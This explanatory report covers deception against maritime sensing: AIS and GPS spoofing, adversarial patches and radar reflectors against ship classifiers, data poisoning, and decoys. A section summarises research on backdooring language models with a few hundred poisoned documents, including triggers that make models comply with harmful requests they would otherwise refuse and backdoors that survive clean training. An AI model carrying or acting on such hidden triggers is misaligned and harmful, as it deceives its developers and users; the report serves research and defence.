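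Faults that make a ship's position appear to jump are common in AIS data. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, examined about 966 million AIS messages from Korean waters. When two ships broadcast the same identity number, software that treats them as one ship shows it jumping back and forth. When a relay resends an old message with a new time, the ship seems to jump backwards. Park and colleagues remove a repeated message only if its position, speed and course all match an earlier one and the ship was reported as moving, because a moored ship normally sends the same values repeatedly. They were left with 48 events that looked like spoofing and 98 in which several ships stopped reporting, as they might under jamming.

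### Ships that falsify their own reports

For a tanker carrying sanctioned oil, broadcasting a false position can be safer than switching off its AIS, because insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign. The deception is meant for regulators and commodity trackers who know the ship only from satellite data, since people at the port can see it.

Raymaker and colleagues describe the tanker Hyperion, which carried Russian oil and came under US, EU and British sanctions in 2025. Its AIS placed it inland near Vladivostok during voyages to China, while other ships on the same route reported normally. A GNSS spoofer in the area would probably have displaced them too. The researchers count between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that probably falsified their own positions. The lower figure includes only vessels with a sustained episode, while the upper one includes any vessel with at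 least one anomalous report.

Satellite images can show whether a particular ship broadcast a false position. Global Fishing Watch, which tracks vessels from public data, and the environmental group SkyTruth compared images with the AIS records of four tankers in the Black Sea. They found strong evidence that all four had broadcast false positions between January and May 2023, probably to hide visits to Russian ports.

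The broadcast may also contain clues. SkyTruth's Bjorn Bergman caught the Russian tanker Kapitan Schemilkin partly because its course and speed lacked the small variations of a real voyage. The antennas that received its reports were also too far from its claimed position, according to SeafoodSource's *Global Fishing Watch, SkyTruth warn of vessels falsifying coordinates*. The second clue is harder to remove because the owner would need a transmitter near the false location, while anyone can add random variation to a file of positions.

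### Warships that were not there

In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen sailing from Odessa toward the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Photographs taken at the time confirmed that both ships were tied up in Odessa. A false track of the destroyer USS Ross followed later that month. Kessler and Zorri suggest that whoever made the tracks may have wanted to pressure NATO or to show the Russian public evidence of NATO aggression. No public evidence identifies the sender.

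Bergman found fake signals for nearly a hundred ships, almost all military, from more than a dozen countries. He told KENW (2021), a US public radio station, that many of the tracks showed American and European warships in the contested waters around Crimea, and that someone had gone to some effort to make them plausible.

Warships are convenient to impersonate because the rules exempt them from broadcasting AIS and they usually don't, so no genuine report contradicts the false one. A false AIS track would be unlikely to fool a navy that was watching those waters with radar, as Russia presumably was. It is more likely to fool journalists, the public and remote analysts. Kessler and Zorri point out that even a crude track may have its intended effect before anyone disproves it.

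### The drone that borrowed other aircraft's identities

Aircraft broadcast their identities much as ships do, through a system called ADS-B. Reuters reported in February 2026 that a Chinese military drone had made at least 23 flights since the previous August while transmitting registration codes that belonged to other aircraft. Most flights crossed the South China Sea. The drone usually appeared as an Ilyushin-62 cargo plane from Belarus, but at other times as a British Typhoon fighter, a North Korean airliner or a business jet. On one flight in August, it used four identities in about 20 minutes.

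The disguise was poor. The drone kept the call sign YILO4200, which analysts had already linked to a Wing Loong 2 surveillance drone. In November it was posing as the Belarusian Ilyushin when the real one took off near Belarus for Tehran. UK Defence Journal noted that the supposed Typhoon flew at the speed and height of a drone and never manoeuvred like a fighter.

Analysts told Reuters that the flights looked like a trial of deception for a conflict over Taiwan. The deliberate code changes make a programming error unlikely, and Chinese military drones normally transmit no identity. The evidence for a link to Taiwan is weaker, because it rests partly on overlaying the flight paths on a map of the island. Reuters' sources doubted that the codes would fully deceive military radar or air traffic controllers, though the codes might waste defenders' time. Liu reported that Beijing made the same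 complaint in 2020, accusing US military aircraft of posing as civilian ones at least 100 times that year.

### Interference in the Gulf during the 2026 war

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, tracking data began to falsely place ships in the Gulf at airports and a nuclear power plant. By 2 March, Lloyd's List had counted 1,735 incidents affecting 655 cargo-carrying ships. The incidents typically lasted three or four hours, and the daily number rose from 350 to 672 over those three days.

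The tracking company Windward counted more widely and reported a larger total of over 1,650 vessels with GPS or AIS interference on 7 March, according to Defense Mirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz*. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) puts Windward's count for one weekend of the shorter June 2025 conflict at about 1,600, including small craft. These counts combine jamming with spoofing, so they measure disruption, not how many crews or analysts believed a false position.

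Experts disagreed about who was doing the spoofing. Humphreys was "quite certain" it was Iran, probably transmitting from a tower or tethered balloon on its coast. Faragher noticed that new hotspots lay closer to the United Arab Emirates and Oman and thought those countries were probably defending themselves against Iranian drones. He also believed that Iran was trying to deny use of the strait, so both experts may have been partly right. AIS data can't settle the question because it shows where receivers went wrong, not where the false signal came from.

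A crew whose screen shows their ship crossing a runway knows to ignore it and steer by radar and eye. Avoiding other ships is harder, because each one's AIS may be broadcasting a false position. On an ordinary day 130 to 150 vessels pass through the strait, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and supertankers need kilometres to slow down or turn. Traffic fell from 120 crossings on 26 February to five on 4 March, though missiles, drones and the loss of insurance cover also kept ships away.

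Some false tracks were less obvious than the circles. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes ships near the Emirates that falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines toward Hormuz. A person or program watching from a distance could mistake them for a convoy.

### Which defences catch which falsehood

No single defence covers all three falsehoods, as the table shows. A later section discusses a separate kind of check, which compares AIS with cameras or radar.

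| Defence | Receiver deceived from outside | Ship falsifying its own position | Track of an absent ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across ships | Yes, if several ships are affected | Only as an unexplained anomaly on one ship | No |
| Transmitter fingerprint | No | No, unless the ship also changes its identity | Yes, if the real ship's radio is on file |
| Matching to radio detections | Yes, for errors of several kilometres | Yes, for errors of several kilometres | Partly, because a silent warship also gives no detection |
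| Directional antenna or signed satellite signals | Yes, aboard the ship that has them | No | No |

### Recognising a transmitter by its flaws

Every AIS radio has small hardware imperfections, such as an oscillator that runs slightly off frequency, which leave a mark on each transmission. Typing another ship's identity into the radio doesn't change that mark. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a receiver on shore could use it. The researchers recorded ships in the Bosphorus in September 2026, trained a neural network on 35 of them, and tested it on traffic recorded at least ten days later.

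The network turns each message into a set of numbers, and the detector measures how far those numbers lie from the messages it has on file. From that distance it estimates *p*, the share of genuine messages that would look at least as unusual. One message proves little, so the detector adds up evidence over many:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln(0.095 / *p*))

An ordinary message with *p* = 0.5 lowers the total by about 1.7, while a suspicious one with *p* = 0.01 raises it by about 2.3. The alarm threshold averaged about 37, so it takes roughly 17 such suspicious messages in a row to set off an alarm. Ships under way report every 2 to 10 seconds, so that many messages would arrive within minutes.

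The detector caught 88.8% of 50-message runs from unfamiliar ships and raised false alarms on 5.3% of runs from familiar ones, but only after the researchers reset its threshold using a few hours of new traffic. With the original threshold, 20.9% of genuine runs set off an alarm. If an attacker were already transmitting under a known ship's identity during the reset, the new threshold would be set to accept the attack.

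A second version of the test checks whether the radio belongs to the ship whose identity it transmits. This matters when one known ship uses another's identity, because both radios are already on file. This version caught 98.4% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. It caught only 58% when an unfamiliar ship claimed the identity of the known ship whose radio most resembled its own. The researchers recommend running both versions together but haven't measured how well the combination works.

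The network may have learned the ships' routes instead of their radios, because the part of the message it was trained on included position and course. To test this, the researchers retrained it on the end of the message, which contains neither. It then ranked unfamiliar ships as more suspicious than familiar ones 87.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% for an equally short piece that included position. The network therefore seems to distinguish ships mostly by their radio hardware.

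The false-alarm rate is a serious obstacle to using the detector at sea. In continuous operation near the reset threshold, it raised a false alarm about once every 433 messages. That amounts to one every 14 to 72 minutes for each ship under way, and a busy strait has dozens of ships. An operator could use the score to decide which ship to look at first, but not to reject reports automatically. When the researchers chose thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell to 63.7%.

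All the data came from one receiver at one site over 13 days. Nobody in the test tried to copy another radio's fingerprint, which other researchers have shown to be possible. Even perfect fingerprinting would not have helped MSC Antonia, because a deceived ship broadcasts its false position from its own radio.

### Matching AIS to independent radio detections

Commercial satellites can locate a ship to within about a kilometre from its radio and radar emissions, but they can't identify it. If a detection matches no AIS track, the ship may not be transmitting AIS or may be transmitting a false position.

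Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, compared a statistical model with a simple rule for making these matches. The rule considers ships that passed within 6 km of the detection and within three hours of it, then chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = distance in km / 6 + time difference in hours / 3

A ship that passed 1 km away three minutes earlier scores about 0.18, and one that crossed the exact spot two hours earlier scores 0.67. The simple rule selects the lower score, so it picks the first ship. Where there was more than one candidate, this rule picked the right ship 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the statistical model and 63.3% for distance alone.

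Grimm and colleagues also removed some ships' AIS tracks to test whether the methods could identify detections with no correct match. The initial filter rejected 70% of these detections because no other ship was close enough. For the rest, the simple rule usually distinguished missing ships from correct matches, ranking the two in the right order about 90% of the time.

These results are probably optimistic. The companies that collect real satellite detections don't make them public, so the researchers made artificial ones by adding random errors to AIS positions. Their simulated satellites never missed a ship or reported one that wasn't there. The researchers also used only cargo ships with continuous, plausible tracks, which left out much of the behaviour a defender would want to catch. With three or four hours between satellite passes, a short deception could begin and end unseen.

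### Antennas and signed satellite signals

A ship can also protect its own receiver. Real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its fake signals from one antenna. A receiver with several antenna elements can compare the directions and reject signals that come from the same one. Raymaker and colleagues list this among techniques researchers have tried in controlled settings. They also cite work on spoofers with several separated transmitters, which would make the directions look more natural.

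Antennas designed to resist spoofing are on sale, and some newer ships have them, but refitting a large fleet is slow and expensive. Humphreys warned that if a crew instead navigated by a tablet with a better GPS chip and had a collision, the insurer might refuse to pay because it hadn't approved the device.

The other approach is to make satellite signals harder to forge. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has offered civilian users a free authentication service. Each satellite sends a short code computed from its navigation data with a secret key, and releases the key a little later. The receiver then uses the key to check the code, which a forger could not have produced before the key was released. GPS offers ordinary civilian users nothing equivalent in 2026, and a ship whose receiver uses only GPS gets no protection from Galileo's service.

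Galileo's codes prove that the data are genuine but not that they came directly from the satellite. An attacker can still shift the computed position by recording real signals and retransmitting them with a delay, because the receiver calculates its position from arrival times. Authentication also can't restore a signal when a stronger one overpowers it. A ship that rejects the counterfeit signal may have no satellite position, but its crew will know to navigate by other means.

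## Fooling the software that recognises ships

A warship that broadcasts no AIS signal still reflects light and radar waves and makes noise. Navies therefore train software to recognise ships in photographs, radar images and sound recordings. An opponent can attack this software through its sensors or its training data.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) includes a typical one. A neural network recognised a ship in a small photograph with 100% confidence. After the researchers added a little specially computed noise, the network labelled the ship an airplane with 99.95% confidence.

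### Why tiny changes add up

A classifier turns an input x, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into an output f(x), such as a probability for each type of ship. A loss function L compares that output with the correct label y and gives a number that grows as the output gets worse. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the model as it is and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

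choose d, from the allowed changes, to maximise L(f(x + d), y)

The limits on which changes are allowed matter most in practice. A computer experiment may allow any pixel to change by up to 2% of its range, while a crew at sea may be limited to what it can paint on a deck.

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and a total above zero means "warship". Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Few people would notice, but every change pushes the total in the same direction:

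shift in score = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

A score of 1 becomes −1. Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, "warship" falls from 73% to 27%.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because about half would raise the score and half would lower it. If every weight had a size of 0.01, a random pattern would typically shift the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the computed pattern causes. Researchers therefore test random patterns too, to check that the computed pattern works better than any clutter in the image would.

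Modern classifiers are neural networks, which respond roughly linearly to small changes in an image but in more complicated ways to larger ones. The attacker therefore works in small steps, calculating how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss (a measure of the classifier's error), adjusting the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeating.

An attacker who doesn't have the model must do these calculations on a substitute. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, measured how much less effective this makes the attack. Their classifier labelled 73% of a set of small everyday pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had the model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. Keeping the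 model secret helped in this test, but not enough to make the classifier useful under attack.

### Paint and patches

An attacker who can edit image files inside a navy's computers has already broken into its network and could do more serious damage there. Without that access, the attacker has to change the ship itself, and can't choose the distance, angle or weather in which the opponent will see it. Glare washes out colours, waves hide part of the hull, and the ship's rolling changes the viewing angle. A 2% change to each pixel would be lost if it were painted onto a ship.

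Attackers therefore usually use a conspicuous pattern, or patch, confined to one area instead of invisible changes. They compute a patch that works on average over many random versions of the scene, such as rotated, shrunken, darker and brighter ones. They can also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, tested adversarial patches on overhead photographs of ships. They attacked three sizes of one detector, YOLOv5, and simulated rain, blur and changes of light only on the ships. Their patches succeeded 49–58% of the time, compared with 7–11% for random patches. Success fell to 31–50% when they computed a patch using one size of the detector and tried it on another.

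Liu and colleagues added the patches to image files, so their tests left out most of what could go wrong at sea. They note that ships are harder to hide than the objects in everyday photographs, because a patch covers only a small part of a large ship. Small craft seen from the shore were also fairly hard to hide. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) reports that hull patches worked in at most 29% of attempts in digital tests.

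In the RAND study's field test, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues computed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, printed them, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. In an earlier digital test, the patches had cut detection to nearly zero. In the drone footage, they confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

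The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch. Unlike a destroyer, an aircraft carrier has room for that on its flight deck, but the pattern would have to survive constant use by aircraft.

The researchers also calculated that a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still let the software find a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. That average is a misleading guide to how long a target could stay hidden, because neighbouring frames look almost alike. A patch that works in one frame will often work in the next, so the failures may come in bursts with long gaps between them.

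Repainting a ship might work at distances where a computed pattern doesn't, because a broad area of colour would remain visible after a patch had blurred away. A 2022 essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute suggests that a model could learn to associate grey hulls with warships and other colours with container ships, so a navy could mislead it by changing a destroyer's colour. The essay also proposes removable structures to change a ship's outline from the side and from above. It reports no tests, and a model trained on varied images might ignore colour.

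### Reflectors and jammers

Ordinary paint makes little difference to synthetic aperture radar, or SAR. An attacker can add bright spots to the image with metal corner reflectors, which send radar waves back the way they came, or transmit a signal that alters the image. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) notes that radar images contain relatively little information, so effective changes have to be stronger and easier to see than in photographs. This visibility is less of a problem for the attacker because few people can read radar images well enough to notice the changes.

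Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues simulated a reflector one foot wide at the centre of each vehicle in a set of radar images. A detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. When the researchers retrained the detector on images containing reflectors, its average precision recovered to 56%. They concluded that reflectors were a poor way to hide, especially since a group of bright spots draws attention.

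Lemeire and colleagues used simulated reflectors of almost the same size but computed each one's position and orientation. Four reflectors succeeded 69.1% of the time, but only 7.4% when the researchers chose the positions at random while still covering every direction. Three reflectors succeeded 40.7% of the time and eight succeeded 82.2%, though eight would be harder to conceal. An arrangement computed against one classifier also fooled another, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, but the success rate was lower for most other pairs of classifiers.

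Retraining may not work as well against these arrangements. The RAND detector had to learn to ignore a reflector that was always in the same place, whereas the defender here wouldn't know which arrangement to prepare for. Both studies also used land vehicles as targets. A ship is much larger than a tank, so four small reflectors would change less of its image, and the ship moves and rolls while the radar gathers echoes, which smears the image.

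The other approach is to transmit a jamming signal. Zhang, Qin and Wang simulated a jamming pattern that lowered a ship detector's average precision to 37.2. They compared it with three patches that other researchers had designed for ordinary photographs. One patch lowered the precision to 64.0, while the other two barely affected it, leaving it at about 90 and 92. The comparison was biased towards their pattern because they placed it on the ships but scattered the patches at random.

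Their proposal also has a physical problem. The researchers subtracted brightness from the image, but a jammer adds energy to the scene. To darken a ship, the jammer would have to send a signal that cancelled part of the ship's echo, which requires precise knowledge of the radar. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue that an opponent who could control a radar image that well would do better to add false objects or hide real ones from everyone than to add patterns that fool only software.

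### Sound under water

A submarine or ship can change its noise by slowing down or switching off machinery, and it can play other sounds into the water. The US Navy's noise-makers of the 1960s and 1970s fooled human listeners by imitating an aircraft carrier. An attack on a sonar classifier could be subtler, because the added sound only has to change the model's score.

The attacker can't edit the recording, and the sound changes on its way to the microphone. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) accounted for this by including the wave equation, which describes how waves travel, in its calculation, so that the pattern would be right when it reached the classifier. The method fooled neural networks, but the paper left for later work a sound that would succeed whatever the background noise, which an attacker would need at sea.

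*On Adversarial Attacks in Acoustic Localization* (Shor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in air, which used sound from an outside source to mislead software that works out a drone's position from sound. The attack assumed full access to the model. As a defence, the researchers varied the timing of the drone's rotors so that the software could recover the clean signal. A ship listening for a distant submarine has no comparable control over the submarine's sound.

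Attackers have different options against active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. The 2024 review *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* describes an attack on side-scan sonar, which makes pictures of the seabed. The attack models how rough surfaces scatter sound, so its changes resemble something the seabed could produce. Its designers used it mainly to make classifiers harder to fool.

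Simple interference may fool recognition software better than a computed attack. In RAND's tests on recorded speech, software that identified speakers was right 82% of the time. A computed attack lowered that to 70%, added static to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the computed attack, which other researchers had designed to corrupt transcripts rather than disguise speakers. But a submarine that emits static to confuse a classifier also alerts the opponent that something is there.

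The sea causes similar errors. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) lists bubbles in ships' wakes, which create false targets, and sharp temperature changes, which bend the path of sound and shift the apparent position of its source. A defender who finds a strange sonar contact therefore has to consider many innocent explanations before suspecting an attack.

The table separates tests on files and simulations from tests with real objects.

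| Sensor and method | Result | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead camera, patch on ship (Liu and colleagues) | 49–58% success | Image files |
| Drone camera, patch on Jeep (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues) | No effect above about 100 feet | Field test |
| SAR, four reflectors by a vehicle (Lemeire and colleagues) | 69.1% success | Simulation |
| SAR, jamming around a ship (Zhang, Qin and Wang) | Missed ships rose from 4% to 41% | Image files |

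### How well the sceptical view has aged

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied. An attacker needed too much knowledge to carry one out and could usually find a cheaper way to hide. They did not study decoys, so their conclusion doesn't cover attacks that make software report a ship where there is none.

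Since then, simulated attacks have worked without the attacker knowing the radar's viewing angle in advance. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) also carried out the first physical attack on detectors that find drones by turning radio signals into images (*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*). They transmitted their pattern over the air instead of editing the images. This avoids the problem that defeated the patches on the Jeep, because the receiver doesn't have to make out a small pattern on a distant surface.

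The sceptical view still largely holds for ships. Attacks on SAR still existed only in simulation when Lemeire and colleagues wrote in late 2025, and the recent ship experiments altered only files. The first attacks to work at sea will probably be transmissions aimed at radio and sonar receivers. There is much less evidence that painting a ship would fool software that analyses satellite images.

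### Hardening a model, and what it costs

The most common defence is adversarial training. The defender generates attacks against the model, adds the altered images to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains the model. *RAFS-Net* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a 9.1% improvement in average precision on a set of altered ship images. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) describes adding 197 patches to a ship detector's training data and retraining the detector for 100 passes. Combining the camera with other sensors left a smaller error than retraining did.

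Adversarial training takes extra computing time and can make a model less accurate on ordinary images. It also protects best against attacks similar to those in the training data. An attacker who obtains the hardened model can compute a new pattern to fool it, and training a model to ignore painted patches does not prepare it for radar reflectors. Under water, the defender may not be able to produce realistic attacks to train on.

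Certified methods guarantee mathematically that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. The calculation is easy for the simple classifier described earlier. If no pixel can change by more than 0.02, the score can't move by more than 2, so an image that scores 3 will keep its label. For a neural network, it is hard to compute exactly how far the score can move, and practical methods use cautious estimates that often reduce accuracy or add computing time.

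An attacker can exceed the limit. A patch in one corner that covers 400 of the 10,000 pixels and changes each by 0.9 shifts the score by 400 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 3.6, which is enough to change the label. The guarantee was correct, but it covered only faint changes across the whole image. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* similarly argues that any such limit is unrealistic for sonar because of the way sound travels.

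Two other defences reduced accuracy when RAND tested them. The first was to keep spare models and switch to one if an opponent stole the model in use. Splitting the training data among three models left each with only 10–12% accuracy when attacked by someone without access to that model, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. The second defence, scrambling the pixels in a secret way, made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 20%.

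RAND's cheaper suggestion was to run detectors at several image scales and compare the results. A patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them, and a person can check the image when the results differ.

### Altered ship tracks at the Naval Postgraduate School

Some software recognises ships from their movements instead of from images. Rowe, Lipow and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data*, tested how easily false data could mislead it. They reduced a week of AIS records from US coastal waters to 15,590 tracks. Each track had attributes such as the ship's average speed, length, width-to-length ratio and average distance from port. The models used these to infer the type of ship, such as a tug, fishing vessel or tanker.

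The abstract refers to eight learning methods, but the text lists nine. The methods are relatively simple, such as decision trees, Bayesian networks and random forests, which take a majority vote among many decision trees. The researchers trained each model on unaltered data and then changed the attributes in the test data. The experiment therefore measured resistance to false reports from ships, not to data poisoning.

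False data affected some methods much more than others. The random forest's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.7%, and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar known ship, was also little affected. Logistic models and naive Bayes, which weigh each attribute separately, were affected most. Naive Bayes did about 70% worse when the researchers shifted an attribute fully in one direction than when they shifted it equally far in the other. Accuracy sometimes rose as the data became more false. The researchers found no major vulnerabilities, and argued that changes large enough to fool every model would be obvious to anyone who inspected the data.

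That conclusion is probably too reassuring. The test data were altered copies of the training data, so the nearest-neighbour method had already stored every ship's original record. When the researchers changed one attribute out of several, the closest match was often likely to be the same ship. The random forest's perfect starting score suggests it had memorised the examples too. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy was 83.1%, or 93.9% after the researchers merged cargo ships and tankers into one class. They also shifted attributes by fixed amounts, while a real attacker would search for the change that did the most damage.

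*Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Rowe, 2023), a summary of the same project, recommends running several kinds of model on the same data and treating frequent disagreement as a warning. Rowe argues that it is very difficult to fool more than one. In the image experiments, however, patches computed for one detector often fooled another. Those detectors were similar, and a random forest and a neural network should share fewer weaknesses. This approach requires maintaining more models and investigating their disagreements, most of which will not be caused by deception.

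### Teaching a rival's model the wrong ship

Data poisoning corrupts a model before anyone uses it. A navy needs examples of a rival's warships to train software to recognise them, and the rival controls what those examples look like. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, deception should begin in peacetime because adversaries are already training recognition systems on images of American ships at sea and in port.

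A navy can fool this software by showing it a false signature. Suppose every destroyer of one class sails for years with a removable frame on its mast and a machine that hums at a particular pitch. Both features reliably identify the class, so a model trained on these ships will probably depend on them. When war begins, the crews take down the frames and switch off the machines, and the model identifies the destroyers with less confidence. If an old cargo ship then uses a matching frame and machine, the model may classify it as a destroyer.

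Models can learn shortcuts by accident. *SRAW-Attack* cites earlier research in which biased radar data led networks to rely on the background instead of the target.

A navy can also keep a ship's real signature out of the data an opponent will use to train future models. If the ship never uses its wartime radar settings or top speed where the opponent can record them, those models will have no examples of either. This differs from emission control, which hides a ship from sensors already in use.

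Both methods are hard to carry out. Crews can't fully practise with equipment they aren't allowed to use, and a few clear pictures of a destroyer without its frame could teach the model to recognise the ship with or without it. The deceiver also can't easily check whether the plan is working. Japan could listen for American alarm in 1941, but a deceiver can't see from the outside what a rival's classifier has learned. The essay bases these arguments on how models learn and offers no experiment to support them.

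The obvious defence is data provenance: recording where each example came from and who labelled it, then excluding doubtful ones. This shrinks the training set, and pictures of a rival's warships are already scarce. Provenance records can expose a forged image or a label that someone changed later, but not the false frame, because the navy's own aircraft took the photograph and the label "destroyer" is correct. Rowe and colleagues similarly point out that storing a false ship report in a tamper-proof record does not make it true.

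### Hidden triggers

A more precise form of poisoning plants a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. As *NCCR* (2025) explains, the attacker adds training examples that contain a chosen feature and gives them all the same false label. The model works normally on other inputs but gives the false label when the feature appears. An attacker who could add images to a ship classifier's training data might include warships that have a certain deck marking, all labelled as fishing boats, then paint that marking on real warships.

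The best evidence on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs comes from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

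Poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in every size of model tested. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Larger models probably didn't need more poisoned documents because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the trigger.

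The researchers chose gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a deception, because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they also used a trigger to switch a model from English to German, and made another model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. These attacks happen during training, unlike prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material a finished model reads.

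The figure of 250 doesn't transfer directly to ship classifiers, which are different models trained on far smaller collections. The public radar collection that Zhang, Qin and Wang used contains 39,729 ships, so 250 would be about 0.6% of it, thousands of times the share in the largest language model's training data. Someone checking labels by hand would have a realistic chance of finding a few. Even so, defenders of ship classifiers probably can't rely on clean data to dilute a trigger either.

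### Whether triggers survive, and how to find them

Developers usually train a language model further before release so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In the experiment with German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger. Clean training had a stronger effect in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Corrupting 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse planted a trigger that worked more than 90% of the time, but a later round of clean training, in which the model learned which of two answers people preferred, disabled it.

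Planted opinions also fade when a model is later trained to follow instructions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how poisoning through public online discussions made models favour one name over another. After instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in the two largest.

But clean training can fail as a defence. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, and one of its two designs survived three further stages of clean training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It may have survived partly because this was far more poisoned data than 250 documents. The trigger was also rare, so later training may have done little to weaken the model's response to it, whereas a planted opinion has to compete with everything else in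 the training data on the same subject.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the surviving backdoors. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced the planted output in at most 0.06% of samples. A near guess at the trigger doesn't help much either. In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the real trigger, and the models behaved normally.

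For image classifiers, a defender can search for a small pattern that pushes many unrelated images toward the same label. If one square of pixels makes the classifier label tankers, ferries and destroyers as "fishing boat", someone may have planted it as a trigger. The search takes time for every label, and it raises false alarms because clean models also have weak spots, which adversarial patches exploit. It can also miss a trigger that isn't a small pattern. *NCCR* gives the example of a pair of glasses in pictures of faces, and on a ship the equivalent could be an ordinary crane or a particular arrangement of containers.

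## Decoys and the cost of attacking them

A decoy produces sensor readings that a real target could also produce, so it can mislead several models at once, as well as people. Adversarial patterns and hidden triggers, by contrast, exploit flaws in a particular model. A decoy can help the deceiver even when the opponent suspects it is fake, because checking a contact takes time and attacking it uses up weapons.

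### What a decoy copies and what gives it away

The simplest radar decoy is the corner reflector, whose three metal plates meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. Doubling the length of the plates makes the echo 16 times as strong. Detection range grows with the fourth root of the echo's strength, so a radar can detect the larger reflector from twice as far away.

The reflector copies the strength of a ship's echo but not its structure. A ship's mast, bridge and hull reflect separately, so the echo spreads along the ship's length and flickers as the ship turns. A reflector's echo comes from one point, stays fairly steady over a range of angles, and drops sharply outside that range. A Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves onto a reflective patch and sends them back, works over a wider range of angles. Neither device gives off an engine's heat, and a raft carrying one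 leaves a wake only if it moves through the water.

An electronic repeater records a radar pulse and returns altered copies, so it can imitate the structure of a target's echo as well as its strength. A 150-metre ship seen end-on stretches a short pulse's echo by about a microsecond, and a repeater can produce the same effect by spreading its copies over that time. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* describes how this technique applies to the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, or MALD, a small American jet-powered decoy. MALD's exact design is secret, so the article relies on a patent for similar equipment. The repeater it describes adds depth to the echo, imitates the flicker caused by spinning engine blades, and varies the signal so that its centre seems to wander as it would across a large aircraft.

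MALD's engine also lets it move like an aircraft, which a reflector on a raft can't do. But it and its engine are still small, and a good camera or heat sensor could show that. A repeater can copy a radar pulse only after it arrives, so if the radar varies its pulses unpredictably, the repeater will struggle to place a false echo closer to the radar than the repeater is.

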